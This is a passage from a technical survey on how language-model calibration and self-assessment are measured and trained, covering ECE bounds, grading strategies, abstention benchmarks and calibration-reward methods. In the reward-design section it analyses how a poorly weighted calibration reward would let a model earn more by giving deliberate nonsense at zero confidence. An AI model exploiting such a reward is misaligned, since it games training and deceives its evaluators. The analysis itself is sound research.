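| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 50% | 0.136 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 2% | 0.011 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 2% | 0.047 |

On MMLU, the more accurate model's floor is half the less accurate model's, but it equals more than half of the model's error rate, compared with about a seventh for the less accurate model.

A rate without its constant can't provide a floor at 14,042 questions, because it describes only how fast the error shrinks as $m$ grows. The value of $L$ is also uncertain. Wang estimates it from the slopes between neighbouring bins and reports values of 2.45 and 5.00 in different tables for Qwen3-Next-80B on MMLU.

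The lower bound also concerns the worst case, in which the gap keeps crossing zero. Wang's own models were nothing like this on MMLU:

| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.96 | 0.840 | 0.12 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.98 | 0.835 | 0.15 | 0.143 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.99 | 0.727 | 0.26 | 0.262 |

ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, and it equals that difference if a model is overconfident at every confidence level. Here the two agree up to rounding, so almost no overconfidence and underconfidence cancelled out, and ECE was about as easy to measure as accuracy. Wang's 95% interval for Llama-3.1-405B is 0.113 to 0.124, so the margin of error is less than a quarter of the stated floor of 0.025. The interval for Qwen3-Next-80B is 0.137 to 0.149. The two ECEs differ by 0.024, so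 the models are tied under Wang's rule, although their intervals are well apart.

A guarantee with explicit constants requires many more graded answers. Ciosek and colleagues add a small random perturbation to each confidence, so they don't have to assume a value for $L$. At the setting they tested, this ensures that accuracy changes at a rate of at most 32, with almost no loss of AUROC. They need about ten million graded answers to bound the calibration error to within about 0.02. Ordinary binned ECE was highly competitive on three of their four synthetic examples, but on the fourth its error stayed large however many answers they used.

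Wang also argues that auditing a system of $K$ steps takes on the order of $L^K$ times as many labelled questions, or 1,024 times as many for ten steps with $L=2$. But the product of the steps' constants is only an upper limit on the whole system's constant, so it can't show that the audit must need many questions. An auditor can treat the system as a single predictor with one final answer, one confidence and one grade.

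### Accuracy gaps and calibration floors

Wang judges published improvements in success rate against a floor meant for calibration. Wang puts typical improvements on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, at 5 to 15 percentage points, and marks them as unverifiable in a table that uses a calibration floor of 0.112. Wang's formula for accuracy, $2\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)/n}$, gives a floor of 0.041, or 4.1 points, which is below that whole range.

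The same happens with the ranking of three models on MMLU subjects. Wang calls 77% of the comparisons noise because the accuracy gaps are smaller than the calibration floors. In high-school macroeconomics, with 390 questions, the best model scored 89% and the worst 78%. Wang counts this difference as noise even though it is about four standard errors. Wang does use the accuracy floor in a separate comparison of 64 model pairs, and only 23% of those are unverifiable or marginal.

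When each subject has few questions, an auditor can pool grades across subjects. Li and Yang (2026), in *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels*, study many related prediction problems whose accuracy curves share a common shape. With 300 subjects and 16 grades in each, recalibrating one subject alone leaves an excess Brier score of about 0.16, ignoring constants. Pooling all 4,800 grades reduces the error in the common shape to about 0.0035. If the curves differ only in height, each subject's shift then adds at most about 0.06. Li and Yang note that their lower bounds apply to recalibration and not to calibration error, which can be zero even when the recalibrated confidences are far from the true curve.

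### Choosing which questions to grade

An auditor can see the model's confidence in every answer before grading any, and can use it to choose which answers to grade. Suppose 90% of a model's answers have a 1% error rate and the other 10% have a 50% error rate. Grades vary far more in the second group, so more of the grading should go there. If the auditor takes 36% of the grades from that group instead of 10%, they can estimate overall accuracy just as precisely with about 43% fewer grades. They must still weight each group by its true share of the answers when combining the results, or the accuracy estimate will be too low. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) gives general methods for choosing test points and removing the resulting bias.

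Wang claims a larger gain, with an error of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon/m}$ whatever the value of $L$. For $L=2.5$, $\varepsilon=0.16$ and 10,000 grades, the formulas give an error of 0.004 instead of 0.034. The auditor uses half of the grades to find where the model is overconfident and where it is underconfident. Once the auditor knows these signs, ECE is an ordinary average without absolute values, and the other half of the grades can estimate it without cancellation.

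The proof assumes that the gap can stay near zero only over a short range of confidences. But a Lipschitz condition only limits how fast a function changes, so the gap could stay near zero everywhere. This happens in Wang's lower bound, where the bumps give every interval a tiny gap of unknown sign, and the auditor has no reason to prefer one interval to another.

In Wang's test on MMLU, choosing 2,000 questions this way gave errors of 0.008 to 0.009 for the three models. But these models were overconfident almost everywhere, so the signs were easy to find and ECE was close to average confidence minus accuracy. An auditor could have computed average confidence without any grades and estimated accuracy from 2,000 random questions with a standard error of 0.008 to 0.010, which would have given ECE almost as precisely.

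### Auditing without grades

Wang's claim that self-evaluation carries "exactly zero information" about calibration comes from comparing two cases, one where $\Delta$ is 0 at every confidence and one where it is 1. The questions, answers and confidences are the same in both, so an auditor without grades must give the same estimate for both, and it will be off by at least 1/2 in one of them.

A gap of 1 is possible only if the model always states 0% confidence and is always right, or always states 100% and is always wrong. For less extreme confidences, the bound is lower. If a model always states 80%, its ECE is between 0 and 0.8, so a guess of 0.4 is never off by more than 0.4. Even so, nobody can guarantee a precise estimate without grades or some assumption about them.

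This result covers only the worst case, so it doesn't show that the model's signals are uninformative. The argument also lets the truth vary while the question and answer stay fixed, as if Canberra might or might not be the capital of Australia. By that standard, an expert who grades answers without an answer key would know nothing about their accuracy. Wang nevertheless extends the result to language models that act as judges, however capable they are.

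Wang's own measurements show that confidence is informative. Across bins of MMLU questions, it had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.95 with accuracy, and all three correlations were significant. Wang replies that confidence did not significantly predict the size of the calibration gap for two of the three models. But these correlations come from a handful of bins. One of them, −0.50 with a p-value of 0.67, is what three bins would give, which is too few to show that there is no relationship.

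Calibration methods that don't use graded answers can work well, but not reliably. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) reports one that lowered the calibration error of the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B on MMLU from 0.175 to 0.048, about the same as temperature scaling fitted to graded answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the error only from 0.286 to 0.142, while temperature scaling reached 0.037. A user without graded answers could not have known which result to expect.

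A small set of human grades can make a large set of machine grades usable. *Noisy but Valid*, a 2026 paper on testing whether a model's failure rate is below a limit, uses a small human-graded set to estimate how often a judge model is wrong. Suppose the judge flags 90% of real failures and 5% of good answers. If it flags 13.5% of all answers, the true failure rate is $(0.135-0.05)/(0.90-0.05)=10\%$. The test also allows for uncertainty in these two rates, so it limits the chance of wrongly certifying a model, even when the human-graded set is small.

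### What finite tests can certify

*A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (ICML 2026) considers measures that compare a model with reality using a class of bounded test functions. If the class has finite fat-shattering dimension, a large enough sample is sufficient to estimate the measure to any precision. Smooth calibration error is one such measure, since it compares real grades with grades simulated from the model's confidences.

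No finite sample is enough to evaluate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because very rare events can determine its value. If a model gives zero probability to a text that occurs once in a billion documents, the divergence is infinite, but a sample of a million documents will almost certainly not contain that text.

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) examines when one test can cover many settings. To estimate a model's error rate in $k$ unrelated settings to within $\eta$, an evaluator needs on the order of $k/\eta^2$ samples. But if the settings are different mixtures of the same questions, and no question is more than twice as common in any mixture as in a shared pool, the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of $k$.

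Certifying that a model never fails is much harder. Wu and colleagues prove that a model's errors can lie among untested inputs, so an auditor may not find them even after making more queries than it would take to write down the whole model. An auditor can estimate how often a model is wrong when it states 100% confidence, but can't establish from random tests that the model is never wrong. Even if all 1,000 test answers are correct, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is still 0.3%.

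## How self-assessment is trained and measured in current models

Most later tests of self-assessment follow a pattern that Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) set in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the answer and asked whether it was true or false. The probability the model gave to "true", which they called P(True), is its confidence in that answer. They also sampled 30 answers to each question and trained an extra output of the model to predict, from the question alone, what share would be right. They called this prediction P(IK), short for "I know".

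P(True) and P(IK) both worked well on familiar questions. When the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, gave an answer a P(True) above 50%, that answer was far more likely to be right than its answers in general. P(IK) was well calibrated on trivia after training on trivia. But on LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage, it had an AUROC of 0.61 and a Brier score of 0.43, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always reporting 50%. Adding LAMBADA and two other tasks to the training improved the AUROC to 0.85 and the Brier score to 0.11. Confidence trained on one kind of question still transfers poorly to others, although models have become far more capable since 2022.

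### Answering or abstaining

Some current benchmarks measure self-assessment only by whether a model answers, without requiring a stated confidence. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It drops the questions from the original 6,000 that had become too easy. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the threshold scoring of section 6 with a threshold of 50% and so a penalty of 1.

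Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, so it must be wrong on about 22% of the questions. For Gemini 4 Carbon, Artificial Analysis reports a hallucination rate of 11%, defined as the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't right. Together with the net score, this gives the rest of the breakdown:

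| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score | Score at a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | about 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | about 2 |

The last column assumes that both models would answer the same questions under the harsher penalty. Fable 5.1's rate of right answers is 9 points higher than Gemini's, and its rate of wrong answers is 17 points higher. That trade-off would be worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half the credit for a right one. When Fable 5.1 doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer roughly 70% of the time.

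The hallucination rate is a poor guide by itself, because a model can bring it to zero by never answering. In an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. In version 1.1, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%. Its net score isn't among the top three, so it can be right on at most about 48% of the questions.

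Abstention has nevertheless improved a great deal. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the benchmark in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 28%, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both above 84%. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%. The benchmark's questions have changed, but this is unlikely to explain the fall from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 4 Carbon, particularly because the questions removed were the easy ones.

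### Stated confidence on hard and easy questions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) does ask for a number. It has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts, and each model gives an answer and a confidence. A language model, o3-mini, then compares the answer with the reference. The leaderboard at Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error,

$$\mathrm{RMS}=\sqrt{\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,(\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b)^2},$$

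which is never smaller than the binned ECE for the same bins, because squaring gives more weight to large gaps. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a Risk Index for frontier models that includes miscalibration on HLE as one of six tests.

When HLE first came out, the models tested had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80%. Both have improved, but they are not independent. A model that always states 100% has a calibration error equal to its error rate, so its calibration appears to improve whenever its accuracy does. The leaderboard, as of autumn 2026, allows a comparison with that baseline:

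| Accuracy rank | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Error if confidence were always 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% | 39% | 45% |
| 2 | 46.5% | 20% | 54% |
| 3 | 46.4% | 51% | 54% |

The second and third models are equally accurate, but only the second lowers its confidence much on questions it is likely to get wrong. Its calibration error of 20% is the lowest among the 53 models with a published figure, followed by 34%. Accuracy has since risen further on HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions, where Claude Fable 5.2 gets 80.2% right and GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2%. A model with 80% accuracy would have a calibration error of 20%, matching the leaderboard's best, even if it always stated 100% confidence.

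The way HLE's questions were selected can also make models look overconfident. Contributors could submit an exact-answer question only if several frontier models had failed it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 candidate questions with 30% confidence and gets 300 right. If the organisers keep only the 700 it got wrong, its calibration error on the exam is 30 points. Newer models that share the old models' mistakes are partly affected too. Errors in the answer key also make models look overconfident, because a model that gives the right answer with full confidence is marked wrong. Outside researchers estimated in July 2025 that around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong. The organisers have been revising the exam since then.

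Models can also be underconfident on easy questions. In April 2025, Scale AI ran the same procedure on GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics problems from section 5. The model o3 got 96.7% right but stated an average confidence of only 84%, with a calibration error of 24%. Three other OpenAI models stated an average confidence of 99% or 100% and had calibration errors of 3% or 4%. Those low errors don't show that the three models can recognise a mistake, because always claiming certainty produces a low error when nearly every answer is right.

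Underconfidence has also appeared on harder tasks. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 estimated its chance of success on a web-search benchmark at about 25%, when the actual figure was about 75%. Claude 4.5 Opus was also underconfident there, while the older GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku were overconfident, so it is no longer safe to say that language models in general are overconfident. Kirgis suspects that developers overcorrected. Another possible explanation, which doesn't require deliberate correction, is that the models underestimate how much searching helps them.

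### A reward with a proper loss in it

As section 5 explained, developers have to train stated confidence separately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do so by subtracting a Brier term from the usual reward for right answers. With $z=1$ for a right answer, $z=0$ for a wrong one and stated confidence $c$, the reward is

$$R=z-(c-z)^2.$$

They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the possible reports compare as follows:

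| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

In general, if the chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is

$$p-p(1-p)-(c-p)^2=p^2-(c-p)^2.$$

The expected reward is highest when the reported confidence $c$ equals $p$, the probability that the answer is correct, and that reward is $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. A worse answer with an accurately reported confidence of 30% would have an expected reward of only 0.09.

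The reward's correctness and calibration terms have to be in the right proportion. With the Brier term alone, an answer given with an honest 60% confidence earns −0.24 on average, while deliberate nonsense given with zero confidence earns 0. A weight of 0.5 on correctness doesn't fully remove this incentive to give nonsense, because an answer with an honest 30% confidence would earn $0.15-0.21=-0.06$. With the Brier score, a weight of 1 is the smallest that removes the incentive for every probability $p$ of being right. With log loss, no weight is enough for every $p$, because the penalties have no upper limit. At a weight of 1, an answer with an honest 60% confidence would earn $0.6-0.673=-0.073$, and honest answers earn less than nonsense whenever $p$ is below about 65%.

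Each answer is either right or wrong, so Damani and colleagues interpret $p$ as the uncertainty of a predictor with limited information or computing power. In practice, $p$ is the share of right answers among the cases that the model can't tell apart. The theorem identifies the best confidence to report given which cases the model can tell apart, but it doesn't limit how many those are. A model that can't tell any of its answers apart maximises the reward by stating its average accuracy every time, like the constant model in section 1.

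### Results inside and outside the training task

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 examples from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples to create uncertainty. They tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other datasets that included trivia, science and mathematics questions.

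| Training | ECE on HotpotQA | Brier score on HotpotQA | Mean ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model trained to predict it | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

After training on correctness alone, the model answered 63.0% of HotpotQA questions correctly, and its ECE was 0.37, equal to its error rate. A model that always reported complete confidence would have the same ECE and the same AUROC of 0.50. RLCR reduced the ECE to 0.03 at almost the same accuracy, 62.1%. It made less progress in distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Always reporting 62.1% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.235, only slightly worse than RLCR's 0.21.

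On the other six datasets, RLCR's mean ECE was seven times its value on HotpotQA, but still less than half that of ordinary reinforcement training. The model also gave high confidence to contradictory answers. If repeated samples produce three different answers to a question with one right answer, the confidences in those answers should add up to at most 1. The totals stayed roughly within this limit on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on the other datasets.

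The reward affects calibration more than asking the model to reflect does. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without that analysis, the RLCR model's ECE rose to 0.09, and its responses used less than half as many tokens.

Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave a similar pattern, with an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 elsewhere. A short preparatory stage, in which the model imitated uncertainty analyses by DeepSeek-R1, lowered these to 0.08 and 0.18. But it also reduced accuracy on the non-mathematical datasets substantially, from 50.9% to 43.8%.

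### Habitual confidence values

A reward can only reinforce confidence values that the model produces. Wang and colleagues, whose mathematics experiments appeared in section 1, sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B before any calibration training. All three models almost always stated one of a few high values. Fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers received the same high values as right ones.

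They treat the choice of a confidence as a choice among fixed values $c_1,\dots,c_K$, which the model states with probabilities $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$. If $u_i$ is the expected reward of value $c_i$ and $J$ is the average reward over all values, the training signal for $c_i$ is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i-J).$$

Suppose the chance of being right is 60%, and the model states 0.95 in 98% of its responses and 0.60 in the other 2%. Counting only the Brier term, the expected reward is −0.3625 for stating 0.95 and −0.24 for stating 0.60, and the training signal in favour of 0.60 is about 0.0024. If the model stated both values equally often, the signal would be about 0.031, thirteen times as strong. Because the model rarely states the better value, training does little to make it more common. With eight responses per question, 85% of the groups wouldn't contain it.

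A second result is that if the model never states a value within $\delta$ of the true chance $p$, its expected Brier score is at least $p(1-p)+\delta^2$. For $p=0.6$ and $\delta=0.2$, that is 0.28, compared with 0.24 for a model that states $p$ exactly. This bound does not depend on the amount of data, unlike the capacity bounds in section 4.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell during training, but AUROC didn't rise and the model kept reporting only a few confidence values. However, its average test AUROC on eight mathematics benchmarks was 0.82, up from 0.72 before training. Reporting few values therefore slows a model in learning to distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones, but doesn't prevent it.

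CalibSFT addresses this by widening the range of confidence values before reinforcement training starts. It samples 50 responses to each question and gives each response a target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own grade (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the right ones get 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, which still average 0.6. It then fine-tunes the model on the same number of responses for each target value, and the model learns reasoning only from the right answers. The targets are a compromise because a model that could perfectly recognise its right answers should state 1.0 for them, not 0.8, and the reinforcement stage has to make that correction.

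Starting RLCR from CalibSFT lowered its average ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on the mathematics benchmarks and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight general-reasoning benchmarks. Starting from CalibSFT also improved ECE and AUROC for four other reinforcement learning methods. Fine-tuning alone didn't generalise as well, and on general reasoning it lowered AUROC from the original model's 0.66 to 0.61.

Finer confidence scales helped mainly on familiar questions. On mathematics, RLCR after CalibSFT had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.159 with three verbal levels and 0.086 with whole-number percentages. On general reasoning, a scale from 0 to 9 did best, with an ECE of 0.167.

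### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model can also report its confidence before it starts to reason, which would let a user stop or redirect an attempt that is likely to fail. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to report its confidence both before and after reasoning. The target for the first report is the share of sampled responses to the question that are correct, and the target for the second is the grade of the particular response. If a model solves a problem in six of ten attempts, the first report should be 0.6 every time, while the second should approach 1 on the six correct attempts and 0 on the four incorrect ones.

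They argue that each position needs its own target, but the argument is stronger for the second report, made after reasoning. Before reasoning, the best report for a model trained on individual grades would still be 0.6, their average, though the training data would be noisier. After reasoning, using a group average as the target trains the model to disregard the evidence in its own reasoning.

Swapping the targets gave mixed results on the training task but worsened ECE on unfamiliar datasets. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the swap slightly improved ECE on mathematics, from 0.028 to 0.024, but raised it on SimpleQA from 0.296 to 0.529. ECE was also worse on the other two unfamiliar datasets, and the same held for a 30-billion-parameter model.

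Finlay and colleagues ran into the same lack of variety as with habitual values. Their training algorithm compares responses to the same question, and if they all state nearly the same confidence before reasoning, the reward can't distinguish between them. They had to train the first report alone for 400 of the smaller model's 500 steps.

On BigMathDigits, the mathematics test that matches the training data, CALIBER gave the smaller model an ECE of 0.028, less than half the 0.059 of the best method with a single report. For the larger model, CALIBER and CoCA-lite, which reports only before reasoning, were nearly tied at 0.022 and 0.023. But CoCA-lite, like the constant model, hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.508 compared with 0.797 for CALIBER.

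The Brier score makes it possible to compare the trained confidences with a constant report of the model's accuracy on each dataset. These are the figures for the smaller CALIBER model:

| Dataset | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits | 1,000 | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.130 | 0.172 |
| TriviaQA | 1,000 | 63.0% | 0.082 | 0.173 | 0.233 |
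| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 38.2% | 0.093 | 0.246 | 0.236 |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | 5.0% | 0.296 | 0.163 | 0.048 |

Training on mathematics produced informative confidence on trivia too. On SimpleQA, however, CALIBER's confidence was far worse than the constant, even though its ECE was the lowest of the seven methods. To match the constant, its confidence would have to reflect the model's 5% accuracy on such questions, which training on mathematics could not have taught it. Its ranking of answers carried over better, with an AUROC of 0.669.

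Training that doesn't address confidence can also worsen calibration. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, fine-tuned three small models on example instructions and tested them on the same multiple-choice questions in up to 42 languages, measuring confidence from token probabilities. ECE rose in ten of twelve comparisons, with the largest increase for Gemma2-2B, from 0.051 to 0.317. In Yoruba, which the fine-tuning data didn't include, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same.

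Label smoothing reduced ECE in all twelve cases. It trains a model towards 90% probability for the correct token and spreads the remaining 10% over the whole vocabulary. This builds in some underconfidence, which here offset the models' overconfidence. Huang and colleagues link the miscalibration to a bound on calibration error for questions that differ from the training data. The bound becomes weaker as a model's internal features become more similar. They rely on earlier evidence that fine-tuning makes features less diverse, so this explanation is plausible but unproven for their own models.

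### What the metrics estimate and which bounds apply

Most of these figures describe one finished model, so the relevant bounds concern sampling error rather than capacity. These bounds depend on assumptions that current tests often violate.

| Metric | Theoretical quantity | Known bound | What fails in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binned ECE | ECE, lowered by cancellation within bins and raised by noise | About 13,500 answers for a margin of 0.05 with 20 confidence values | Small test sets, and questions unlike those in training |
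| RMS calibration error | Root-mean-square gap between accuracy and confidence | Sample sizes for squared gaps, after correction for noise | Questions selected because models failed them, and model-graded labels |
| Brier score | Expected proper loss, at least the square of ECE | Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed model, PAC-Bayes bounds for a fine-tuned one | Wrong labels and shifted questions |
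| AUROC | Chance that a right answer outranks a wrong one | A version of Hoeffding's inequality for pairs, limited by the rarer kind of answer | Too few right answers, and ties between a few habitual values |
| Net score | Average payoff at a threshold of 0.5 | Hoeffding's inequality | A prompt that changes when the model abstains |
| Hallucination rate | Share of wrong answers among responses that aren't right | Binomial limits, from those responses only | Models that hardly ever answer |
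| VC-inspired volume | Accuracy and calibration averaged by category | None that holds as stated | Small categories and jury labels |

Sampling error alone makes some of the published rankings uncertain. For the net score on 6,000 questions, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 3.5 points at 95% certainty, which is too wide to separate Claude Opus 5.5's 48 from Claude Fable 5.1's 46. The larger CALIBER model has an ECE of 0.025 on GPQA Diamond, but the benchmark has only 198 questions, so the standard error of accuracy could be as high as 0.035 even though Finlay and colleagues sampled twelve answers to each question. They also chose the best of five training checkpoints for each method on the same 1,000 mathematics questions that they used for the final comparison. With five candidates, Hoeffding's margin for an average such as accuracy grows from 4.3 to 5.1 points. This correction is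 small, but it is one of the few calculations in current practice that use the size of a hypothesis class.

When a model grades the answers, its errors can distort AUROC more than ECE, especially when right answers are rare. Suppose a model gets 5% of the questions right, and the grader accepts all of those answers along with 2% of the wrong ones. Measured accuracy rises only to 6.9%, which hardly affects ECE. But more than a quarter of the answers marked right are wrong, and a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as about 0.72.

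Measured calibration depends on the prompt. In experiments by Kadavath and colleagues, P(True) was poorly calibrated without examples in the prompt and reasonably calibrated with twenty. Replacing one answer option with "none of the above" made calibration considerably worse. Sampling bounds therefore hold only for the prompt used in the test. Filtering responses also limits what the results cover. Finlay and colleagues discard responses that break the required format or get stuck in repetition, but a deployed system would still have to handle those failures.
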